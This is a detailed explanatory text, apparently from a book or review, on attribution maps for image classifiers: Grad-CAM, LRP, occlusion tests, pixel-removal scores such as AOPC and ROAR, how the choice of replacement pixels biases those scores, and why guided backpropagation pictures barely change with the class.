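Before the final ReLU, these totals are exactly half the occlusion scores, which were 1 and 6 for class 1 and 3 and −3 for class 2. The final ReLU removes the evidence against class 2. Selvaraju and colleagues included it because maps without it sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class and located objects less accurately. They also proposed a second map, which reverses the sign of the gradient to mark regions whose removal should make the network more confident in the class. For class 2 this map is (0, 1.5), which marks the right-hand pair.

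Grad-CAM matches occlusion exactly only for inputs like A, where each feature is active in only one place. Input D has a falling edge in each half. Its Grad-CAM map for class 1 is (1, 1.5), but its occlusion scores are 0 and 1. Averaging the gradient assigns credit to every position where a feature is active, even one that max pooling discards. Here that reveals the left-hand edge as a substitute, but in other cases it could highlight a region that has no effect.

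Selvaraju and colleagues compared several kinds of map with occlusion maps on 2,510 real photographs. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps put the regions in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Grad-CAM agreed more closely with the occlusion maps, at 0.254 against 0.168 for guided backpropagation, and the researchers concluded that it was more faithful to the network. But 0.254 is a weak correlation, so a Grad-CAM map is not a substitute for covering a particular region and rerunning the network.

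Grad-CAM also located objects better than the 2013 method, which combined a gradient saliency map with colour segmentation. On the same VGG-16 network, the share of images with a wrong label or box was 56.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.1% for the older method, counting only the most probable class.

### Guided Grad-CAM

A 14-by-14 map can locate a cat but cannot show why the network predicted "tiger cat" rather than another kind of cat. Guided backpropagation shows fine detail, but in a photograph of a cat and a dog it highlights both animals. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel, which keeps the fine detail only in the region the coarse map highlights. In the researchers' example, the result for "tiger cat" showed the cat's stripes, ears and eyes but not the dog. Using the deconvnet in place of guided backpropagation gave similar results but introduced artefacts.

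For class 1 on input A, copying each Grad-CAM value to both pixels of its pair gives (0.5, 0.5, 3, 3). Multiplying this by the guided backpropagation map, (1, −1, −2, 2), gives (0.5, −0.5, −6, 6). The product shows the direction of each edge and gives more weight to the right-hand one. For class 2, the product is (4.5, −4.5, 0, 0). The opposing edge is missing because both maps are zero there.

Guided Grad-CAM combines location with fine detail but does not test what happens when a region is removed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that guided backpropagation's pictures hardly depend on the network's weights, and Guided Grad-CAM shares this weakness.

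A map can locate an object convincingly even when the network assigns its class a low probability. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. Grad-CAM still located both animals, which they presented as a sign of robustness, although the network gave the dog a probability of only about 10⁻²⁰. The map showed where the evidence for a dog was, but not how little that evidence affected the final answer.

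Separating a cat from a dog is also an easy test of whether a map is class-sensitive. *CASE* (2025) compared the top 5% of features in the maps for each network's two most probable classes. Grad-CAM's maps often did not differ significantly, especially for the ResNet and VGG networks. Some overlap is reasonable, since the two classes are often similar and may depend on the same evidence. One response is Finer-CAM, which Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* as explaining why a class scored higher than a similar one.

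### Two studies with crowd workers

Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether people could tell which category a map was for. They chose photographs that contained objects from exactly two categories and made maps for 90 combinations of image and category. They showed the maps to 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked which of the two categories each map depicted. Nine workers judged each map.

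| Map | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44% |
| Deconvolution | 53.33% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 61.23% |

Guessing between two categories would be right about 50% of the time, so people could learn little about the class from either of the older methods, deconvolution and guided backpropagation. They did better with Guided Grad-CAM but still chose the wrong category in nearly four cases out of ten. Guided backpropagation did worse than deconvolution, even though the researchers found its pictures more pleasing.

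The second study tested whether maps help people recognise the better of two networks. It compared AlexNet with the more accurate VGG-16, using only photographs that both had classified correctly. Fifty-four workers saw a map from each network and rated which seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable) to 2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable). The average rating was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

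Workers thus preferred the better network with either method, and Guided Grad-CAM scored only 0.27 higher than guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation scored 1.00 even though workers in the first study could not tell which class its maps were for. The preference for VGG-16 may therefore have come largely from the overall look of its maps, such as cleaner outlines, rather than from evidence for a particular class.

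### Doctors, nurses and a copyright tag

Maps are most useful when they raise a suspicion that someone can test. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from an image search engine. It performed well on other images from the same source but reached only 82% accuracy on a more general test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers counted the people in their training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images per class the same, and the retrained network reached 90%.

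The improvement supports their diagnosis, but it comes from a new network trained on different images. Editing an image tests the original classifier directly, and Lapuschkin and colleagues did this for a classifier that labelled photographs as "horse".

Their horse classifier was a Fisher vector classifier, not a convolutional network. This older design summarises hand-designed descriptions of small image patches and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. It and a convolutional network both did well at recognising horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard benchmark of 9,963 images. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks images that contain the object above those that don't. The Fisher vector classifier scored 80.45% and the network 81.60%, which gave no reason to suspect that the two recognised horses differently.

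LRP maps highlighted the horse and rider for the convolutional network. For the Fisher vector classifier, they concentrated on the lower left corner of some photographs, where there was a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had reported it in the years the benchmark had been in use. The researchers then edited two images to test whether the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag.

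| Image | Tag | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a horse | Present | Horse |
| The same photograph | Removed | Not a horse |
| Sports car on a meadow | Absent | Not a horse |
| The same picture | Added | Horse |

Removing the tag works like an occlusion test and shows that the classifier needed it to recognise this horse. Adding it to the car shows that the tag could produce the answer "horse" without a horse present, which occlusion cannot establish. The convolutional network's answer for the horse hardly changed when the tag was removed, so the editing probably had not damaged the photograph in some general way.

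Two photographs are too few to show how often the classifier used the tag, so Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the maps for all the horse photographs by similarity, a procedure they called spectral relevance analysis. The groups revealed four strategies, several of them shortcuts: detecting a horse and rider, detecting hurdles and other signs of a riding competition, detecting the tag in upright photographs, and detecting the tag in wide ones.

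The Fisher vector classifier also recognised boats largely by the water at the bottom of the image, the shortcut that Zeiler and Fergus had wanted to rule out for their network. It classified a picture of a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane", while the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for a boat in the convolutional network.

The convolutional network also learned a shortcut. It required square images, so the researchers had filled the margins of its training photographs by repeating the border pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes, this mostly produced plain blue strips, which the network learned to use as evidence. The researchers missed this when they inspected the maps by eye, and found it only by grouping them. Changing how they filled the margins strongly affected the network's output. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (2026) presents tools for this kind of analysis across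 a whole dataset.

### When the maps disagree

*A deep learning-based computational pipeline predicts developmental outcome in retinal organoids* (2026) applied gradient saliency, Guided Grad-CAM, occlusion and five other methods to the same convolutional networks. The networks predicted from microscope images how retinal organoids, small pieces of lab-grown retina-like tissue, would develop. The methods produced quite different maps for one organoid. Methods based on Grad-CAM produced compact hotspots, methods that alter the input produced separate patches, and gradient methods produced broader, more diffuse patterns.

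Much of this contrast comes from how the methods work. An occlusion map cannot show detail much finer than its patch, and a Grad-CAM map starts from a coarse grid. A difference in texture alone therefore does not mean that the methods give conflicting evidence about the network. A difference is more serious when one method highlights a region that another leaves dark. In that case, one can cover the region and measure how the network's output changes.

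Researchers sometimes choose between maps by appearance. *Deep learning finds convergent melanocytic morphology despite noisy archival slides* (2025), a study of stained skin tissue, applied Guided Grad-CAM and integrated gradients to one network. Its figures show Guided Grad-CAM because the maps were "more visually distinct". Visual distinctness is a sensible reason to choose an illustration, but it is not evidence about the network. Eshghi and colleagues warn that a sharp map can be unfaithful, and that a faithful one can reveal that the network uses an unwanted shortcut.

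*Beyond Occlusion* (2025) used two tests to compare saliency maps for a network that detects prostate cancer, and the tests favoured different methods. The first removed the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how far the network's score fell. Occlusion did better than a version of LRP on this test. The second compared the maps with outlines drawn by pathologists, and two gradient-based methods related to Grad-CAM clearly came closest. These results are compatible because the regions the network depends on can differ from those pathologists consider important.

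The researchers in that study wanted to know whether faster maps could replace occlusion in practice. They gave an expert 87 tissue slides with maps from two of the faster methods, and withheld the occlusion maps to avoid influencing him. He judged that both methods marked the cancer patterns identified in an earlier study, and that one of them, CAM, also marked patterns of healthy tissue. His judgement supports using the faster maps to point pathologists to relevant tissue, but it cannot show that the network relied on that tissue.

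The same issue arises outside photography. *Signal or noise* (2026) evaluated 12 attribution methods on networks that classify electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), using 873,710 recordings and nine diagnoses. Tests that altered the input showed that some methods identified the features the networks needed better than others. The maps also varied between versions of the network and depended only partly on what the networks had learned. The paper therefore recommends using such maps cautiously in medicine, and only with task-specific checks.

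## Scoring maps by removing pixels, and the problem of what replaces them (2014–2026)

When two attribution maps of a photograph disagree, covering the disputed region and rerunning the network can settle that case, but choosing between two methods requires a score over thousands of photographs. Nobody knows in advance which pixels a network relies on, so the maps cannot be compared with a correct answer. Researchers therefore began to score maps by removing the highest-ranked pixels and measuring how far the network's output falls. Something has to replace the removed pixels, however, and the network responds to the replacement too.

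### The 2015 comparison

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, compared gradient saliency maps, deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They sorted the regions of each photograph from most to least important according to the map, replaced them in that order and recorded the class score f after each step. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, the result for one image is

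AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) × Σ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k from 0 to L.

AOPC stands for the area over the perturbation curve. It is large when the score falls early, which happens when the map ranks the regions the network relies on above the rest.

In the four-pixel network, the AOPC for input A depends on which pair of pixels is replaced with zeros first. Removing the right pair first takes the score of class 1 from 7 to 1 and then to 0, so the AOPC is (0 + 6 + 7)/3, or about 4.3. Removing the left pair first takes the score from 7 to 6 and then to 0, so the AOPC is about 2.7. A map that ranks the right pair first therefore gets the better result.

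Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images each from ILSVRC2012, which contains ImageNet's photographs of objects, and from SUN397 and MIT Places, which contain photographs of scenes. One network classified the objects, and another, trained on MIT Places, classified both sets of scenes. In each image, they replaced 100 regions with random colours, each region measuring 9 by 9 pixels, or 0.157% of the image. They repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance, and also replaced regions in a random order for comparison.

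LRP had the largest AOPC on all three collections. Deconvolution came second and clearly beat the random order. The saliency maps came last. They did worse than the random order on SUN397, but on MIT Places they started out clearly better. Samek and colleagues attributed this difference to the network's training on MIT Places images, and thought its derivatives were less meaningful on the different images in SUN397.

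They also compared how well the maps compress, since a map full of irrelevant speckle makes a larger file.

| Average size as a PNG file | SUN397 | ILSVRC2012 | MIT Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 183 KB | 177 KB | 183 KB |
| Deconvolution | 166 KB | 164 KB | 167 KB |
| LRP | 154 KB | 154 KB | 155 KB |

The order is the same as for AOPC, but file size is weak evidence. A blank map would compress best of all.

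### How LRP divides up the score

At each layer, LRP divides the class score among the units that produced it. If unit i has activation aᵢ and a weight wᵢⱼ to unit j in the layer above, its contribution to j is zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ. The relevance R of unit i is then

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ′ zᵢ′ⱼ) × Rⱼ.

Each unit therefore passes its relevance to the units below in proportion to what each contributed. Under LRP's conservation rule, the total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel values add up to the class score. Relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged, and in a pooling layer it goes to the position of the maximum.

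For class 1 on input A, the score of 7 consists of 1 from F and 6 from 2G. The first two pixels contributed 2 and −1 to F, so they receive 2 and −1. The last two contributed 0 and 3 to G, so they receive 0 and 6. The map is (2, −1, 0, 6), the same as gradient times input.

The rule fails for class 2, whose score is 3 − 3 = 0, because it would divide by zero. One remedy adds a small constant to the denominator, but then conservation is no longer exact. For class 2 it gives a blank map because there is no score to distribute, even though each edge changes the score by 3. A second version of LRP treats positive and negative contributions separately. Samek and colleagues tested both versions, and the one with the constant did slightly better.

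### Why LRP won

All five researchers who ran the comparison were among the six who had introduced LRP, so their reasons for its success deserve some scrutiny. They gave three main ones:

- A saliency map answers a different question: which changes would affect the score, rather than what in the image already counts as evidence.
- Deconvolution discards negative evidence and does not normalise its signals, so the values in its maps have no clear relation to the class score. LRP keeps evidence of both signs. When Samek and colleagues asked why a handwritten 3 might be a 9, LRP marked the gap at the upper left, where a 9 would have a stroke, as evidence against it.
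- LRP uses the activations from the forward pass at every filter, whereas deconvolution uses little more than the switches.

They also pointed out that the test does not assume conservation. If anything, they thought, it slightly disfavoured LRP, because LRP treats a score of 0 as complete uncertainty and the networks had not been trained to give 0 that meaning.

These are fair points, but the test measures what happens when arbitrary content replaces a region, which is much closer to what LRP is meant to measure than to what the gradient measures. An unsigned saliency map also ranks strong evidence against the class alongside evidence for it, and removing the evidence against the class raises the score and lowers the map's AOPC. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a saliency map is a poor guide to which regions to remove, but it does not show that the map measures sensitivity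 badly.

### How a cover creates evidence

Scoring a map by removing pixels is a series of occlusion tests, so the score has the same faults as those tests. An occlusion map made with the same regions and replacement has a built-in advantage, because it ranks first the region whose removal lowers the network's output score most. If the replacement itself affects the network, that effect also raises or lowers the map's score.

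Input D = (3, 1, 3, 0), which has a falling edge in each half, shows how this happens. The table gives the result of changing only D's first pixel.

| First pixel | Class 1 score | Occlusion score, class 1 | Class 2 score | Occlusion score, class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (original) | 3 | | 9 | |
| 0 | 5 | −2 | 8 | 1 |
| 1, the same as its neighbour | 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | −2 | 15 | −6 |

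Setting the pixel to 0 turns the left pair into (0, 1), a rising edge that was not in the image. G increases from 0 to 1, which adds 2 to the class 1 score and subtracts 1 from the class 2 score. A map that ranked this pixel as important evidence for class 2 would seem to pass the test, because the class 2 score fell. But setting the pixel to 1 removes the left edge without creating a new one, and neither score changes.

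Covering the whole pair with a single value avoids the problem in this network, because each filter takes exactly one pair as input. In a photograph, filters overlap every border of the cover and respond to it.

Real networks also respond in unexpected ways when part of an image is covered. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, placed a black rectangle over part of an aerial image of farmland. The network's confidence in "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99. With most of the image black, it was still 0.38.

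An image with a black or grey block in it is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike any image the network was trained on, so the network's answer may be unreliable. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, describe a known bias in which covering part of an image pushes a network towards particular classes, such as "checkerboard". *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes the fall in score to both lost information and the strangeness of isolated pixels, which the test does not separate.

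### What to put in the gap

Random pixels were an early alternative to grey. Zhou and colleagues used small random patches in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) to find the part of an image that activates a unit, and Samek and colleagues used random colours for their scores. This approach assumes that noise is neutral on average, and it requires repeated draws. If the first pixel of D takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often, class 1 scores 3.5 on average, which shrinks the artefact from 2 points to 0.5. Repeating the draws is also slow. Two configurations of the 2015 test took about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation.

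Zintgraf and colleagues (2017) drew the replacement from more plausible content. As Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) describe in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, their method takes a patch from the same position in another image, or samples values from a normal distribution fitted to the surrounding pixels. Ideally, one would average the network's output over everything that could plausibly fill the gap,

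f(visible part) = Σ f(visible part, filling) × p(filling | visible part).

Blücher and colleagues explain that, with the true probabilities, this gives exactly the prediction that the visible pixels justify. In practice, nobody knows those probabilities. A normal distribution is a reasonable model of a patch of sky but a crude one of an eye. The method also takes several forward passes per patch.

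Fong and Vedaldi (2017) replaced the fixed patch with a mask of any shape. Their method searches for a mask that lowers the class score as much as possible while changing the image as little as possible. The mask controls how strongly the method blurs each part of the image, though noise or a constant colour can replace the blur. Blurring avoids sharp new borders, but it assumes that a blurred object no longer counts as evidence. The search has to run separately for each image. It can also find a small change that misleads the network instead of one that removes the object, since both lower the score.

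RISE (2018), by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, multiplies the image by many random masks with values between 0 and 1. It gives each pixel the average class score over the masks, weighted by how visible the pixel was. Suppose the masks for input A either fully show or fully hide each pair. Class 1 scores 7 with both pairs visible, 1 with only the left, 6 with only the right and 0 with neither. The left pair gets (7 + 1)/2 = 4 and the right pair gets (7 + 6)/2 = 6.5.

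RISE's masks fade gradually, altering a pixel more the closer it is to the centre of the hidden segment (*Smooth-edged Perturbations Improve Perturbation-based Image Explanations*, 2024). For example, halving the first pixel of D leaves the class 1 score at 3, whereas blacking it out raises the score to 5. But RISE still relies on the assumption that darkening is neutral, and it needs one forward pass per mask.

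Inpainting fills the gap with an estimate of what was probably there. This works only if the estimate removes the evidence without adding any. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, can fill the gap realistically but may draw an object from another class. Blücher and colleagues suggest averaging over several fillings, which multiplies the computation. Inpainting can also restore the evidence it was supposed to remove, for example by giving a half-covered dog another plausible ear.

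*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) scored maps by filling in the removed pixels with a simple form of inpainting. With integrated gradients, the network's output fell fastest at first, but the decline then stalled. The review links this to adversarial examples, images with small changes that mislead a network, and reports no such effect for occlusion or LRP. Inpainting therefore had not removed all the artefacts.

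A replacement can also be too similar to the original pixels to hide them. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring hidden segments. Filling each segment with its own average colour hid less information from the network than filling them all with one fixed colour, whichever colour was used. The difference was larger for smaller segments, because they are often nearly uniform and filling them with their average colour hardly changes them.

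Some networks don't need removed pixels to be replaced. A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches, so it can run with some left out. Ordinary convolutional networks require a full grid of pixels.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues also introduced two scores that later studies often use. The deletion score removes pixels from the photograph in the order the map gives, and a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion score starts with a blank image and adds pixels in the same order, and a larger area is better. Xu, Plumbley and Wang (2026), in *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition*, found that this procedure cannot distinguish between different maps in some conditions, and that factors unrelated to a map's quality affect the result.

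Out-of-distribution images can change deletion scores considerably. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) scored RISE maps for the ResNet-50 network at 0.411 with ordinary deletion and 0.256 with a version that corrects for such images. The two values are not directly comparable, but they show that a deletion score means little without the details of the procedure.

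### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to make the replacement pixels neutral by training networks on images that contain them. Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), replaces the top-ranked pixels of every training and test image with the average colour, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images. If the new network does badly, the removed pixels probably carried useful information.

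They first removed 90% of the pixels at random from ImageNet photographs and measured how well ResNet-50 could classify what was left.

| Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 76.68% |
| 90% of pixels replaced, new network | 63.53% |
| 90% of pixels replaced, original network | 0.5% |

Most of the information needed for classification was still there, but the original network could hardly use it. A large fall without retraining is therefore poor evidence that the removed pixels mattered.

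Hooker and colleagues showed the same effect on an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left to remove.

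The main experiment tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on ImageNet, Food 101 and Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking on all three image collections and at every level of removal. They did no better than a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector that does not use the network. SmoothGrad did not beat the random ranking either.

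Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy derivative before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy derivatives. The two are closely related because

variance = average of the squares − square of the average,

and the average derivative is often close to zero. Positive and negative derivatives cancel in ordinary SmoothGrad, but their squares don't.

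The "worse than random" result seems to apply to gradients ranked by their signed values. Squaring the gradients, without averaging over noisy copies, lifted all three basic methods slightly above random, and squaring could change the ranking only if the original ranking used signed values. Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values, which put derivatives in the same order as squares do, so the 2013 saliency map probably belongs slightly above random. That is still a poor result, since a random ranking requires no network.

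### Objections to retraining

The new network may not use the same pixels as the original one. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR shows how well a method finds the key features of a dataset, rather than those that one particular network uses. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged the difference but argued that a drop in accuracy still makes it very likely that the original network used the removed pixels. If accuracy stays high, the original network may still have used them, because the remaining pixels can repeat the same information.

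A new network can also learn from the shape of the gap. If a map marks a bird precisely, replacing those pixels with one colour leaves a bird-shaped silhouette, and the new network may recognise the bird by its outline. A good map could then score badly. This might explain some of the poor results, though Hooker and colleagues did not test it.

A map's smoothness also affects its score. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10. With guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM scored much better than those two methods and slightly better than the paper's own. The researchers suspected that the smoothness of Grad-CAM's maps gave it this advantage, and smoothing their own maps closed the gap. Scattered removals leave neighbouring pixels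 that carry much the same information, so a map's ROAR score depends on how compact its marked areas are as well as on whether they are the right ones.

Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs to compare eight methods, so it used CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet. ROAR is useful for comparing methods in research but impractical for checking a map of a single photograph.

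### Rankings that change with the replacement

Without retraining, the choice of replacement can change which method ranks first. Blücher and colleagues ranked three methods in four ways, combining two replacements (content from a random training image or a diffusion model's inpainting) with two removal orders (most or least influential regions first). When the least influential regions are removed first, a good map keeps the score high for as long as possible.

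| Place | Training image, most influential first | Training image, least influential first | Diffusion, most influential first | Diffusion, least influential first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated gradients |
| 2 | LRP | Saliency | Saliency | LRP |
| 3 | Saliency | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients | Saliency |

Integrated gradients came first in two of the tests and last in the other two. A researcher who wanted to promote the method could truthfully report that it came first by choosing only the settings used in those two tests.

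To compare replacements, Blücher and colleagues removed regions in random order and recorded the network's average confidence in the original class. They called this average the reference out-of-model-scope (R-OMS) score and treated a high value as a sign that the network still handles the altered images reliably. The choice of replacement changed the score by 0.188 on average, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the regions.

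Plain patches affected two versions of ResNet-50 very differently, although both had the same architecture. One was trained with a newer procedure that heavily altered the training images, and its confidence stayed high even when patches hid much of the photograph. Whether a grey square is neutral therefore depends on how the network was trained, and a person cannot judge it by looking at the picture.

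However, the R-OMS score measures how much the network can still recognise, which is not quite the same as whether the test is fair. The network's confidence, and therefore the score, also stays high if the replacement fails to hide the object, as when inpainting restores it.

Blücher and colleagues proposed ranking methods by the symmetric relevance gain, which is the gap between the curve with the least influential regions removed first and the curve with the most influential removed first. A replacement that damages every image lowers both curves, so much of its effect cancels out. The measure ranked the methods consistently across 40 combinations of replacement, region and network. This consistency does not prove that the ranking is right, but it prevents anyone from choosing settings that make a particular method win.

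The replacement appears to matter less for some comparisons. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) evaluated ten methods mainly with black pixels, and reported the same trends with blur, noise and other replacements. Their measures differ from those of Blücher and colleagues, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Elisha and colleagues also note that deletion and insertion scores track one class at a time, so they cannot show whether a map explains why the network chose that class over a similar one.

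### Aerial photographs and radar images

Images taken from above make the problem worse. Farmland or forest can fill the frame, leaving no background, and a patch often hides only a small part of the class. Many satellite images also record light outside the visible range. Zero is a convenient replacement value, but it has no physical meaning in a thermal image, for example.

Klotz and colleagues tested five attribution methods and ten metrics for scoring them on three collections of such images. They checked the metrics with MetaQuantus, a program that tests whether a metric's scores stay stable under changes too slight to alter the network's prediction and respond to changes that do alter it. An ideal metric would get 1. The two metrics based on removing pixels got 0.56 and 0.60. The best metric, which measures how stable a map is under slight changes to the image, got 0.79.

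For one of the removal scores, they also varied the settings on satellite images with ten bands.

| Replacement | Order of removal | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Average value | Least relevant first | 0.75 |
| Average value | Most relevant first | 0.64 |
| Black | Most relevant first | 0.61 |
| Random values | Most relevant first | 0.58 |

The order in which pixels were removed made a larger difference than what replaced them. One reason is that when a class covers most of an image, removing its most relevant pixels leaves many similar ones.

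The two removal scores also disagreed about occlusion maps. One ranked them first on two of the three collections, while the other ranked them last of the five methods on the third collection, at 0.48, not far above the 0.44 for a random map.

Schlegel and Hänsch studied a network that finds flooded areas in satellite radar images, where water usually looks dark. They compared five replacements: the lowest value in the image channel, the average of the land pixels, a value drawn from the surroundings, a patch from another image, and the region's own pixels in shuffled order.

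The lowest value looks like water, so placing it on land makes the land look flooded. The resulting maps marked the land as more important than the water. The researchers then removed regions in the order these maps gave. The network's accuracy in outlining the water stayed nearly level until about 60% to 95% of the most relevant regions were gone, depending on the type of scene, so the maps had ranked the wrong regions first.

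Other replacements produced opposite maps for the same images. In scenes with wide rivers, maps made with the land average showed the water supporting the prediction and the land working against it, while maps made by shuffling the pixels showed the reverse. Shuffling keeps a region's brightness but destroys the arrangement of its pixels, so these maps mostly highlighted the shoreline.

Replacing pixels with the land average, values from the surroundings or patches from other images gave broadly similar maps. This agreement would be more convincing if the replacements differed in kind. Most pixels in the collection show land, so all three usually inserted something that looked like land.

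Scoring the maps also required a replacement for the removed pixels. Schlegel and Hänsch first tried random noise, but the network classified the noisy regions as water whatever had been there. Replacing water with the average land value and land with the average water value worked better, but this suits only a task with two classes. They did not find one replacement that was best for every scene, and recommend choosing and justifying a replacement for each application.

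### What a careful occlusion test reports

A good report of an occlusion test now includes the following:

- the output measured (a class score or a probability), and the size, shape and stride of the patches;
- the replacement, with a check that it does not itself look like one of the classes, as the dark radar patches did;
- the results for at least two replacements of different kinds, such as a constant colour and inpainting, with any regions where the sign changes;
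- for random replacements, the number of draws and how much the results varied;
- the effect of covering regions chosen at random, for comparison;
- if the test scores a map, the curves for both orders of removal.

For the first pixel of input D, such a report would give three occlusion scores for class 2: 1 when the pixel is replaced with black, −6 with a bright value, and 0 with the neighbour's value. A reader could then see that the score depends on the replacement value, and that the test gives no reason to call the pixel evidence for or against the class.

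## Deconvolution pictures that hardly change with the class (2016–2023)

Most of the detail in deconvnet projections and guided backpropagation maps comes from the photograph, and it changes little when the user asks about a different class. These maps look much sharper than occlusion maps, but their sharpness doesn't make them better evidence. They do have the advantage of needing no replacement for hidden pixels, whereas the result of an occlusion test depends on the replacement used.

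In *Salient Deconvolutional Networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi found an early sign that deconvolution pictures hardly change with the class. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) summarises their finding as a lack of "neuron discriminativity" in some of these methods, meaning that a viewer can tell little from the picture about which neuron the backward pass started from.

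### How random filters redraw an image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained why deconvolution pictures hardly change with the class. They used a trained VGG-16 network and a photograph of a tabby cat to compute maps for the highest-scoring class and several random classes. The saliency map changed greatly from class to class, but the deconvnet and guided backpropagation pictures stayed almost the same.

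Their explanation begins with a network that has learned nothing. It has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected output layer, and every weight is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. A filter w is active on an image patch y if the weighted sum w·y is positive, and guided backpropagation draws only active filters. If inactive filters count as zero, the average is

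E[w × 1(w·y > 0)] = (c/√(2π)) × y/‖y‖,

where 1(w·y > 0) is 1 for an active filter and 0 for an inactive one, and ‖y‖ is the length of y as a vector. The average of many random filters is therefore a scaled copy of the patch.

The pair (0, 3) from input A shows why. A two-pixel filter is active on this pair exactly when its second weight is positive. Its first weight is as likely to be negative as positive. Over many active filters, the first weights therefore average out to 0, while the second weights have a positive average. The average filter points along (0, 1), the same direction as the pair. The same cancellation happens for any other patch, because active filters fall on either side of the patch's direction equally often.

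For c = 1, the formula gives the following averages for input A.

| | Left pair | Right pair |
|---|---|---|
| Input A | (2, 1) | (0, 3) |
| Average over random filters | (0.36, 0.18) | (0, 0.40) |

The proportions within each pair are correct. The right pair is longer than the left one in the input, but both averages have the same length because the formula divides each patch by its own length. If all patches are about equally long, as Nie and colleagues assume, the network reproduces the input image.

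The class affects the picture only through the output layer's weights, which are also random. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights, so it adds up copies of the image with only positive weights. Another class has different weights, but with enough filters the sum hardly changes.

The plain gradient keeps the negative weights, so half the copies have a minus sign and cancel the others on average, which leaves noise. A deconvnet discards negative signals but ignores whether each filter was active, so it averages over all the filters. Their mean is zero, so the result is also noise.

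Adding max pooling makes the deconvnet redraw the image too, though less exactly. A switch points to the largest response in a neighbourhood, which is usually positive, so the switches mostly select active filters. But a neighbourhood may contain no positive response, and a filter with a positive response may be passed over because a nearby response is stronger. Nie and colleagues suggest that these mismatches might cause the texture-like patterns in deconvnet pictures.

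The number of filters needed for a good copy grows with the number of weights in each filter. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1. A fully connected unit has a weight for every number in the image, so a fully connected layer would need far more units.

Leon Sixt pointed out an error in the original proof of the result for guided backpropagation. The formula above comes from the corrected version.

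### Clear pictures from untrained networks

Nie and colleagues checked these predictions on the photograph of the tabby cat, using networks with random weights.

| Untrained network | Plain gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One convolutional layer, 256 filters | Noise | Noise | Recognisable cat |
| The same with max pooling | Noise | Recognisable cat | Recognisable cat |
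| One fully connected hidden layer, 4,096 units | Noise | Noise | Noise |
| VGG-16 | Noise | Recognisable cat | Recognisable cat |

The pictures from the untrained VGG-16 reproduced the photograph's fine details. In another test of guided backpropagation, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units produced a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters, even though the researchers had shrunk the image for the fully connected network. The small filters in convolutional networks are therefore part of the reason these pictures look good.

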